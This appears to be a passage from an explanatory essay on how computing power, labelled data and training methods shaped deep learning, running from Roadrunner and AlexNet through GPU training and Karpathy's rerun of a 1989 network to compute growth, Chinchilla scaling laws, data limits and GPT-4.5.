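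Roadrunner had enough memory, though using it would have been awkward. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Roadrunner—Open Science Projects* (2008) gives a total of 98 terabytes, or about 32 gigabytes per node. AlexNet's 60 million parameters take up a quarter of a gigabyte, so every node could have held a copy. Training GPT-3 takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 2.8 terabytes in total, because the program has to store each parameter, its adjustment and a running record of earlier adjustments. The programmers would have had to cut the network into almost 90 pieces and pass results between them constantly.

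It would also have been very hard to keep all the chips in use. AlexNet's developers updated its parameters after every 128 images. Roadrunner had 12,240 Cell chips, so giving each chip a whole image would have left about 99% of them idle. Much larger batches would have used more chips, but researchers didn't learn how to train with them without hurting the results until about 2017. The eight minutes is therefore only the time the arithmetic would have taken, and nobody could have achieved it with the methods of 2012.

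It would have been better to train a separate network on each of Roadrunner's nodes, because the field depended on trial and error, and thousands of experiments would have been more valuable than one very quick result. At its share of the machine's Linpack speed, a node would have taken about 16 days to train one AlexNet, so Roadrunner could have trained 3,060 different versions in that time. At a tenth of that speed, this would have taken a little over five months.

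Using Roadrunner for AI would have required writing new software first, because according to TechTarget's *IBM Roadrunner*, programmers wrote all of the machine's software specially for its mixture of chips. One reader of Wladawsky-Berger's post complained that programs for such computers were either secret or "scratched together by researchers". PetaVision shows that a skilled team with IBM's help could get a neural simulation running fast, but few AI researchers had such help.

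The time traveller in this story also brings data and methods that nobody had in June 2008. Researchers published ImageNet, the source of AlexNet's photographs, in 2009. AlexNet also relied on several training techniques that were new or not yet widely used, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. With the data and methods available in 2008, researchers used the same machine to find the edge of a circle.

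### Who was allowed to use it

Most AI researchers could not have used Roadrunner anyway. It was open to unclassified science for six months in 2009, while staff learned how to run large programs on it. A committee chose ten projects from across Los Alamos, according to *Science at the petascale* (2009). None of the ten was about AI. Their subjects included dark matter, the family tree of HIV, laser fusion, breaking nanowires and exploding stars. Roadrunner then did classified work until the laboratory retired it in March 2013, when it was still among the world's 25 fastest supercomputers.

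Civilian supercomputers were more open. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Awards Supercomputer Access to Cutting Edge Projects* announced 66 projects for 2009, which reviewers had selected for scientific merit and technical readiness. The key areas were astrophysics, climate change, new materials, energy production and biology. An AI group could have applied, but it would have had to show that its program was ready to run on thousands of processors, and hardly any AI programs were.

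The PetaVision brain simulation ran on Roadrunner while engineers were verifying the machine's performance, and Modha's team ran its simulations on Dawn while Livermore was still installing it. *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (Vu, 2009) quotes a Livermore manager who was glad of the simulations because they helped find faults in the new system. With this kind of access, researchers could set a record, but they couldn't come back every week with a slightly different program, as developing a learning method usually requires.

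The fastest supercomputers of 2008 had enough raw speed to train AlexNet, so a lack of speed there did not cause the four-year wait. A shortage of computing power on researchers' desks may have contributed. A 2008 desktop running at ten billion FLOP/s would have needed about a year and a half to train AlexNet once, which is too slow for developing a method that takes many attempts to get right. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less computation. That would have taken the same desktop about 12 days, so for this result Yudkowsky was right that a researcher who knew what code to write could have managed with an ordinary computer.

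GPT-2 is a borderline case, since training it would have occupied the world's fastest computer for between two weeks and half a year. GPT-3 would have been out of reach. A researcher in 2008 who knew exactly how to build and train it, and who had all the text and sole use of Roadrunner for the machine's entire working life, would have been about halfway through training when Los Alamos switched it off.

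## Graphics chips, data and training methods from 2008 to 2012

A 2008 desktop computer would have needed about a year and a half to train AlexNet once. In 2012 its designers trained it in under a week on two graphics cards made for computer games. By then researchers also had a huge new collection of labelled photographs and better training methods, so faster hardware doesn't explain all of the progress.

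### Why neural networks suit graphics chips

In a neural network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, each unit multiplies every input by a separate parameter and adds up the results. The layer therefore has a table of a million parameters, and passing one image through it takes a million multiplications. The 1,000 sums do not depend on each other, so different processors can compute them at the same time. Processing 100 images together produces 100,000 independent sums. Computing these sums is called matrix multiplication.

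Training uses the same table twice more. The program compares the network's answer with the correct one, works backwards through the layers to find how much each unit contributed to the error, and then calculates an adjustment for every parameter. The last two steps are matrix multiplications of about the same size as the one that produced the answer, so training triples the computation for each example.

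Each adjustment to a model's parameters during training starts from the values the previous adjustment produced. This makes it hard to divide the examples among separate computers, as Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) explain in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*. A GPU avoids the problem by splitting up the work within each adjustment. The card they used, an Nvidia GTX 280, had 240 small processing cores, while the main processor in the same PC had two.

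Moving data in and out of the card was slow. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers took 20 milliseconds, most of it spent on these transfers. Raina and colleagues therefore kept all the parameters in the card's memory throughout training and loaded the examples in large batches.

### Larger networks on a single card

They tested the method on restricted Boltzmann machines of several sizes. One with about 600,000 parameters trained 13 times as fast on the card as on the PC's processor. One with 45 million parameters trained 73 times as fast, because larger tables gave the card more independent sums to work on. Training this larger machine on a million examples took 29 minutes instead of almost 35 hours. A deep network with about 100 million parameters took around a day to train on the card and would have taken several weeks on the processor. The deep belief networks other researchers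 had published ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters.

These speedups agree with those Aron reported in 2008. Like Aron's results, they leave open whether larger networks give better answers, because Raina and colleagues measured only training speed.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) did test this in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, using the same model of card. They trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits with another 10,000 for testing. Other researchers had moved to increasingly complicated methods, partly because plain networks with many layers did not seem to work. Cireşan and colleagues wanted to know whether these plain networks really failed or only needed more training time.

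They used plain backpropagation, which was decades old by then. Their largest network had 12 million parameters and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. The best previous result, from a more complicated method, was 39. That lead could be luck, since chance typically shifts a count this size by about six. But the improvement over a 2003 plain network with a single layer of 800 units, which misread 70 digits, is too large to be luck. A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) combined several of these networks and reduced the count to 31 in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*.

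The 12-million-parameter network took almost five days to train. The graphics card ran the training calculations 40 times as fast as the processor, so training without it would have taken about six months. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", though they expected the best methods to combine the two.

They also used computation to make up for a shortage of data. A network with 12 million parameters can easily memorise 60,000 images and then do badly on new ones, a problem called overfitting. So before each pass through the training set, their program slightly rotated, stretched and warped every digit, so that the network rarely received exactly the same image twice. This works because people know that a slightly slanted 7 is still a 7. But distorting a photograph of a poodle can't produce one of a beagle,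 so a network that has to recognise ordinary objects needs many more real photographs.

### The case that data was the limit

Some researchers thought the field had spent too much effort on methods and too little on collecting examples. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) pointed out that language researchers were still comparing their methods on a million words or less, although hundreds of billions of words were available online.

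Banko and Brill chose the task of deciding which of several easily confused words, such as "weather" and "whether", belongs in a sentence. Nobody has to label the answers by hand, because any well-edited text already contains the right word, which a program can blank out and use as the answer. *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, their companion paper, describes training five learning methods on up to a billion words of news, literature, scientific abstracts and government transcripts, then testing them on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*.

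Accuracy kept rising up to a billion words, by roughly the same amount each time the training text grew tenfold. The worst method trained on about 20 million words did better than the best method trained on one million. The simplest method, which only counts the words that have appeared on either side of the blank, was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. So researchers who compared methods on small collections may have been choosing the wrong ones.

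Banko and Brill examined the mistakes that one method still made after training on a billion words, and judged that 42% came from sentences where the nearby words don't determine the right choice. In "It's like you're king of the hill", for example, "your king" would fit the nearby words just as well. More text won't fix such mistakes, because the program needs a better way to use the rest of the sentence. A reply the following year, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, found that even a billion words were not enough to reliably estimate how common some words are.

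In 2007 Google researchers took the same idea much further by training language models for translation on up to two trillion words. The training consisted of counting how often short sequences of words occur. A translation program can use these counts to give higher scores to candidates that read more like ordinary text. The researchers' very crude way of scoring unfamiliar sequences came close to the best method as the amount of text increased. Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, also at Google, argued more generally in 2009 that simple models with a lot of data usually beat elaborate models with less. They thought speech recognition and translation had progressed further than other language tasks because people produce transcripts and translations for their own purposes, and programs can learn from these.

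Data and computing power are hard to separate here. Raina and colleagues cite both the Google work and Banko and Brill's as cases where simple models did better than elaborate ones because they needed little enough computation to train on far more text. One of Banko and Brill's five methods couldn't run on more than 100 million words. A researcher with a faster machine could have trained the elaborate methods on as much data as the simple ones.

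The internet was full of photographs, but unlike well-edited text, few came with reliable labels, so people would have to add them by hand. For similar work on text, Banko and Brill had estimated that checking the part of speech of every word in a billion-word collection, at about 5.5 seconds a word, would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million at $10 an hour. They thought better tools might reduce the cost to a few hundred thousand dollars.

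The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li nevertheless decided to build such a collection for images. She came up with ImageNet in 2006, according to VentureBeat, and her team published it in 2009. They collected photographs from the web and paid people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for small sums. ImageNet grew to more than 15 million images in about 22,000 categories, while most earlier collections had tens of thousands of images. From 2010, an annual contest used a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images.

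To make ImageNet, the team needed the many photographs that people had taken with cheap digital cameras and put on the web, and a way to pay thousands of strangers to label them. A supercomputer would have been little help with this work.

### Sixteen thousand cores and two gaming cards

Google then tested how much a very large network could learn without labels. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. They trained a network with a billion parameters on these frames, when other large networks had around 10 million. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. They trained the network to represent each frame with a small number of active units and then rebuild the frame from those units. Doing this well requires units that respond to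 things that often appear in the videos.

One unit responded to faces. On a test set of faces mixed with other pictures, it was right 81.7% of the time, while answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%. The team then removed the frames containing faces and trained the network again. The best unit scored only 72.5%, no better than a very simple filter, so the original network had learned from the faces in the videos. Other units responded to cats and human bodies.

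Le and colleagues suspected that slow training had kept other researchers from getting results like this. Those researchers had shrunk their images and networks to finish in a reasonable time, and their networks had mostly learned to detect edges and blobs. After further training with ImageNet's labels, Google's network chose the right one of about 22,000 categories 15.8% of the time, compared with around 9% for the best previous result.

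In 2012 a University of Toronto team won the ImageNet contest with much less hardware. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained their 60-million-parameter network, AlexNet, for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which had cost about $500 each at launch (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). The contest allowed five answers per photograph and counted an error only if all five were wrong. The Toronto entry had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed ways of describing images.

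The winning entry averaged the answers of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all 15 million ImageNet photographs. But a single network trained only on the contest images had an error rate of 18.2%, so most of the lead did not depend on the averaging or the extra photographs.

The basic design was decades old, but Krizhevsky and colleagues added several newer methods. They thought the most important was a change to what each unit does with its sum. Older networks passed the sum through an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends. Where the curve is flat, adjusting a parameter hardly changes the output, so training is slow. AlexNet's units used a simpler rule:

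output = max(0, sum)

A rectified linear unit changes a negative sum to zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. In a test on small images, a network with these units reached the same training error six times as fast as one with the older curved function. The team wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older function.

Another method, dropout, ignores a random half of the units in some layers each time the network receives a training image. This reduces overfitting because units can't depend on particular other units. Dropout roughly doubled training time, so it would have been much less attractive on slower machines. The team also trained the network on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs. Without these copies, they would have had to use a much smaller network, even with 1.2 million photographs.

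Using two graphics cards let Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton double the number of filters in most of the convolutional layers, which reduced the error rate by 1.2 percentage points. Other refinements each reduced it by about a point or less. The researchers wrote that their results would improve if they simply waited for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

In a prologue and epilogue written a few years later, the three said that neural networks had disappointed people in the 1980s because the networks needed far more labelled data and "hugely more computation". But they called Li's dataset the "essential missing ingredient". This is fairly strong evidence that data was important, because they were crediting someone else's work over their own network and GPU code.

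The Google experiment also did not need 16,000 cores. Coates, Huval and colleagues reproduced it on three machines with four gaming cards each (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013). (Hooker's figure of four GPUs for this project is the number in just one of these machines.) Their network had 1.8 billion parameters and trained in a couple of days, and the unit that best detected faces was right 88% of the time on a similar test. The cards were cheap, but the machines needed high-speed connections between them. For a network of 250 million parameters, a card could do the calculations for an image in milliseconds, but sending the results to another machine over an ordinary office network would have taken at least eight seconds.

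Coates and colleagues then used 16 machines to train a network with 11 billion parameters. It did slightly worse than the smaller one at detecting faces, and clearly worse on bodies and cats. They had not found a design that made good use of the extra size, and thought that new algorithms might be needed. AlexNet had less than a hundredth as many parameters, and image recognition systems followed its design for the next few years. At this point, labeled data and a suitable design helped much more than making the network another six times larger.

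### Rerunning a network from 1989

All these experiments changed several things at once. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to separate the causes by rebuilding a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had made in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The original network had fewer than 10,000 parameters, learned from 7,291 small greyscale images and took three days to train on a workstation.

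On Karpathy's laptop, the same training took 90 seconds, about 3,000 times as fast as the original. The rebuilt network made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in 1989. He used shrunken MNIST digits because the original images had been lost, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But the network's accuracy was roughly the same after 33 years of faster hardware.

He then added newer methods one after another, keeping the network about the same size. Separately, he trained it on about seven times as many images.

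| Version of the 1989 network | Mistakes on 2,007 digits |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt as closely as possible | 82 |
| With a newer way of scoring its answers | 87 |
| Also with a newer way of adjusting parameters | 72 |
| Also with training images shifted by up to a pixel | 43 |
| Also with dropout and AlexNet's type of unit | 32 |
| With 50,000 images and none of the newer methods | 54 |
| With 50,000 images and the newer methods | 24 |

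Used alone, the newer methods removed about 60% of the mistakes, and the extra images removed about a third. The larger gain therefore seems to have come from better ideas. Someone who had known these methods in 1989 could have used them at once, although training would have taken almost four times as long, or nearly 12 days on the old workstation.

The extra data needed even more computation. Karpathy ran the larger set through the network 100 times, for a total of 5 million images counting repeats, compared with about 168,000 in the original. That would have taken around three months at the speed of the 1989 workstation. So even if LeCun's team had had 50,000 labelled digits, they would have had trouble using them.

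After these changes Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He thought further large gains would require a bigger network, and that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make progress. In *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019), LeCun also wrote that the available hardware and software tools had greatly influenced progress in neural networks.

AlexNet's designers thought its new type of unit was their most important change, but the unit made no substantial difference when Karpathy tried it by itself in the 1989 network. That network was already quick to train, so there was little to gain from a unit that speeds up training. A researcher who could only run small networks might have tried the unit, seen little benefit and dropped it. This supports Moravec's view that people need fast machines to find the right ideas.

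The experiment is a limited guide to history because Karpathy already knew which methods would work, while the field took decades to find them. Reading digits is also an easy task, and the relative contributions of methods, data and computation could be quite different for photographs.

### What was missing in 2008

Whether computing power was the limit depended on the task. For handwritten digits, it was. Researchers had had the MNIST dataset since 1998 and backpropagation for longer, so Cireşan and colleagues mainly needed a new graphics card. Nvidia released the GTX 280 in June 2008, the month of Roadrunner's record, and had released its CUDA programming language only a year earlier. Before CUDA, programmers had to express every calculation as a set of graphics operations.

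For photographs, the most serious shortage in 2008 was of labelled images, because ImageNet did not yet exist. By their theoretical speeds, two GTX 280 cards could have done AlexNet's arithmetic in about ten days, although the network would have had to be smaller because each card had only a third of the memory of the cards used for AlexNet. Even with a much faster machine, researchers that year would mostly have trained networks that memorised a few tens of thousands of pictures.

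By the end of 2009 researchers had both ImageNet and fast enough cards, but AlexNet didn't appear for almost three more years. In that time people wrote efficient GPU code for convolutional networks, found the new type of unit and dropout, and became convinced that the attempt was worth making. McCarthy and Yudkowsky were right that ideas were also missing. But these ideas were mostly improvements to a method from the 1980s, found by people who were training networks on fast hardware. They were much less profound than what either man had in mind.

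Cheap graphics cards were better for this work than one enormous computer. AlexNet trained at about a trillion FLOP/s, roughly a thousandth of Roadrunner's speed, but the Toronto team could use their two cards whenever they liked. At five or six days per run, they could train about 65 full-sized networks in a year. They removed layers to see the effect, compared versions with and without each refinement, and reduced the size of the training adjustments by hand when a network stopped improving. Groups in California and Switzerland were doing similar work on their own cards.

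Cheap hardware also let researchers test an unpopular idea without anyone's approval. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that in 2012 the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. Experts with that opinion would probably not have given a neural network project months on a supercomputer, but a research group could buy two gaming cards for about $1,000. Coates and colleagues wanted their cheaper system to let many more groups experiment with very large networks. They had shown how to train a network with 11 billion parameters but had not found a good use for one that large, and they hoped other groups would.

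## How performance rises with training compute

When Coates and colleagues trained their network with 11 billion parameters in 2013, nobody could predict whether a larger one would be worth its cost. Within seven years, researchers could predict one kind of improvement quite accurately before training began, and developers were spending millions of dollars based on these predictions.

### How fast training compute grew

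In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, a blog post that estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems from AlexNet onwards. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5-fold a year. AlphaGo Zero (2017) used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet (2012). Chip performance per dollar improved far more slowly, so most of the growth came from developers using more chips and running them for longer.

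Later counts include more systems and give a slower rate. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. Part of the difference arises because the earlier trend ended with AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than most systems of its time and made the trend look unusually steep. By Epoch AI's estimates, training compute rose about a billionfold between AlexNet and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is a fivefold increase each year, or a doubling roughly every five months.

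Many people took OpenAI's figures as a sign that very capable AI was closer than they had thought. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the figures supported the opposite conclusion at least as well. He reasoned that if people had underestimated how fast computing power was growing, they must have overestimated how much progress each increase produced.

If AI systems gained 100 points on some scale between 2012 and 2017, someone who believed that training compute had grown tenfold in that time would expect another 100 points from the next tenfold increase. But growth of 300,000 times is about five and a half tenfold increases, so each one would have brought only about 18 points. Garfinkel added that compute couldn't keep growing this fast, so progress would probably slow soon, at a level that people would find disappointing. He noted that drug companies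 spend more and more on research without discovering drugs any faster, and that nobody in the industry treats the rising spending as good news.

One reply is that the argument assumes people knew how capable AI systems were. Nobody had a precise scale, so the systems of 2018 may have been better than they looked. Another is that returns to computation may not be steady. If a system needs roughly as much computation as a brain before it can do most of what people do, then small returns below that level are weak evidence of what happens above it. Garfinkel had considered this second reply and thought it needed an independent estimate of the threshold, a reason to expect that developers would reach it before growth stopped, and a reason to think that reaching it would be nearly enough. He doubted that anyone could make all three convincing. His doubt about the first was reasonable, because estimates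 of the brain's computation ranged from Moravec's 10^14 operations per second to IBM's figure of almost 10^18.

He was also right that the growth OpenAI had measured wouldn't last. But the disappointing plateau did not happen, partly because developers kept increasing their spending for much longer than seemed likely in 2018.

### The forecast of a slowdown

In January 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that the growth of training compute would soon slow and might already be slowing. Their reasons were that training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and training very large models causes congestion as thousands of processors exchange results. They thought developers almost certainly could not overcome all three problems well enough to sustain the previous decade's growth.

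Training compute clearly could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI reported. At that rate, a training run in mid-2026 would have needed 2.3 million times as much computation as GPT-3. Nvidia's H100 chips reach perhaps 40% of their top speed in practice, so at $2 an hour per chip, the run would have cost about $1 trillion.

The forecast did less well when measured against the slower rate. Training compute grew by a factor of nearly six a year from AlexNet to GPT-3, then by a little over four a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. After five years at the lower rate, the largest models still used more than a thousand times as much computation as GPT-3.

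CSET also expected researchers to shift partly from using more compute to developing better algorithms and programs for particular applications. Its example was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and did not need a record amount of computation. Researchers improved their algorithms, but the leading companies put most of their money into larger general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, and finds that using more computation in the first stage of training still makes models more capable. Money has therefore been a much weaker limit than it seemed in 2022.

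### What loss measures

Developers were willing to pay so much partly because they had formulas, called scaling laws, for estimating how well larger models would perform. Scaling laws predict loss, which measures how badly a model predicts data. They apply to pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, when the model learns to predict each token in a huge collection of text from the tokens before it.

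To explain how to calculate loss, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability:

loss = −ln(probability of the correct token)

A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 25% gives 1.39, and a probability of 10% gives 2.30. A model that was certain and correct would have a loss of zero. The tester calculates the loss for every token and takes the average, which is 1.46 for these three.

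Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.46 is a perplexity of 4.3, so the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

### The formula

The most widely used scaling law comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss after training, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E, A, B, a and b are constants that researchers find by training many smaller models and fitting the formula to the results.

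E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It isn't zero, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure which name follows "My sister is called". A/N^a is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the loss added by having a limited amount of text. The first shrinks as N grows and the second shrinks as D grows, but both shrink more and more slowly.

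A second rule connects the formula to training compute, C:

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 comes from the two operations per parameter that each token needs, which training triples.

Hoffmann's team published values for the constants. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed the study's data from one of its charts and found that those values did not fit the data well. Their own fit gave roughly E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

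Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The penalty for size is 482 divided by (7 × 10^10)^0.348, which is 0.081. The penalty for text is 0.075. Adding both to 1.82 gives a loss of 1.976.

With ten times as much computation, the developer can make N and D each about 3.2 times as large, because C is proportional to N multiplied by D. The table shows the results of three such tenfold increases in a row, with costs based on the same assumptions about H100 chips as before.

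| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for text | Loss | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.976 | $0.8 million |
| 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 220 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.054 | 0.049 | 1.923 | $8 million |
| 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.036 | 0.032 | 1.889 | $80 million |
| 5.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.024 | 0.021 | 1.865 | $800 million |

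Each tenfold increase in training compute removes about a third of the loss above E. The first lowers the loss by about 0.05, which raises the typical probability the model gives the correct token from 13.9% to only 14.6%. The second lowers the loss by 0.03 and the third by 0.02, although the third takes a hundred times as much additional compute as the first. These are steeply diminishing returns, as Aron had found with film ratings in 2008.

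### From Kaplan to GPT-3 to Chinchilla

Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the first well-known scaling laws for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that the loss followed smooth curves over a range of more than a millionfold. The shape of a network, such as whether it had many narrow layers or fewer wide ones, made little difference. Using ten times as much training compute, divided well between network size and amount of text, reduced the loss by about 11%.

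They also recommended that a developer with ten times the computation make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced a few months later, tested this approach. OpenAI trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens each. The larger models' loss stayed close to the curve set by the smaller ones. The largest model could also do many tasks that nobody had trained it for. For example, if a user typed a few example translations followed by a new sentence, the model would usually translate the new sentence.

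GPT-3 is quite strong evidence that computing power comes first, because its basic design was the same as that of the smaller models. But it also depended on a recent idea, since researchers had invented that design, the transformer, only three years earlier.

Hoffmann and colleagues then found that the 2020 advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, with about as much computation as DeepMind had used for the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, but on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on a broad exam, compared with 60% for Gopher.

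Hoffmann's team traced the mistake mainly to the schedule that sets how much each training step adjusts the model. The adjustments normally shrink towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of all lengths, so the shorter runs ended before the schedule did and looked worse than they would have with a schedule that fitted their length. This made it hard to see how much a small model could gain from more text.

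According to the formula above, a developer who divided its computing power as Hoffmann's team recommended could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 40% less. Finding that division took hundreds of training runs, which used a lot of computing power, though little compared with the savings.

Developers don't always follow the 20-to-1 rule. It gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but a smaller model takes less compute to run afterwards. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

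### Why loss doesn't predict abilities

OpenAI used scaling laws to predict GPT-4's loss accurately from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth as much computation. GPT-4's abilities were harder to predict.

GPT-3's smooth loss curve did not show how large the model had to be before it could do arithmetic. The largest version got almost every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit ones. The next largest, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only about half the time and nearly always failed on longer ones.

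One reason is that loss is an average over all tokens. Imagine a text of 1,000 tokens, two of which are answers to sums. If a model raises the probability it gives each answer from 10% to 90%, it has more or less learned to add, but the average loss falls by only 0.004. In the table above, the first tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by more than ten times that amount, and the average doesn't show which predictions improved. The model might have learned a dozen new skills or just got slightly better at predicting punctuation.

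The GPT-4.5 team at OpenAI thought about this in terms of compression. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space, because it needs to record only what it would predict wrongly. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, this explains why small improvements in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in what a model can do. A program can best compress the answers to millions of sums by learning addition. This makes it plausible that lower loss brings new abilities, but it doesn't help predict which ones.

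Researchers have also disagreed about whether abilities appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of tasks on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the sharp jumps mostly came from how researchers marked the answers. Steady improvement can produce a sharp rise in scores when an answer counts as correct only if every part of it is right. For example, a model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 50% of the time will get the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per digit it gets 33% of answers right, and at 95% it gets 77%.

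Schaeffer's team was probably right about many of the tasks. But this has limited use for forecasting, because a person who needs the sum needs all five digits, and a forecaster would have to measure the right partial skill in advance. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about the loss figures that OpenAI published in 2026, saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

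### Running short of text

The formula requires more text as well as more computation. In the last row of the table, the model trains on 44 trillion tokens. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of public text good enough for training, and expected developers to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

By the 20-to-1 rule, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and need 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. That's about 46 times the figure in the last row, which is itself close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If training compute grows fivefold each year, developers will reach that amount around the end of 2027, less than two and a half years after Grok 4's release. After that, they can still make models larger, but the penalty for text will stop shrinking.

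This limit is less strict than it sounds. Models can train on the same text more than once, and a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes work almost as well as fresh text. Developers can also have models write new training text, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. They can choose better text, too. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) ran small-scale tests of pretraining methods from 2019 to 2025 and found that improvements in the text saved more computation than improvements in the models did.

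In 2001, Banko and Brill complained that language researchers were ignoring most of the text available to them. Twenty-five years later, developers use so much of it that they have to think about what to do when it runs out. Bengio and colleagues list data, along with energy, among the bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030.

### The disappointment of GPT-4.5

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model. Andrej Karpathy, who had rebuilt the 1989 digit network, had early access and wrote that it had taken about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. He found it a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to. When he asked people online to compare the two models' answers to five prompts, most preferred GPT-4's answer on four of them. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for output from GPT-4.5 as for output from GPT-4o, its standard model,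 and removed GPT-4.5 from its developer service within five months.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, compares several models' pretraining loss with their scores on a capabilities index that Anthropic uses. The figures, which came out in late 2026, make it possible to check whether larger models had stopped bringing worthwhile gains, as many people concluded.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
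|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher, so pretraining a larger model did improve results. But o1 and o3 scored even higher with almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o. OpenAI had improved them through reinforcement learning, rewarding them for reaching correct answers after long reasoning. Since o1 was already available when GPT-4.5 came out, customers could compare the expensive new model with one that was better at difficult problems.

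The disappointment probably arose mainly because reinforcement learning had become a much better use of money, not because scaling laws had failed. Diminishing returns also played a part. A scaling law predicts that ten times the computation will reduce loss modestly, and customers noticed that modest improvement.

### The acceleration of 2026

Outsiders had to guess at most of this until OpenAI published its pretraining losses on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that most of a modern AI system's intelligence comes from training it to predict text, and that other methods mainly harness that intelligence. He therefore thought loss was the best way to track progress.

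OpenAI measured its models' losses on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. Code is more predictable than ordinary writing, so these losses are much lower than those in the worked example and are not comparable with them.

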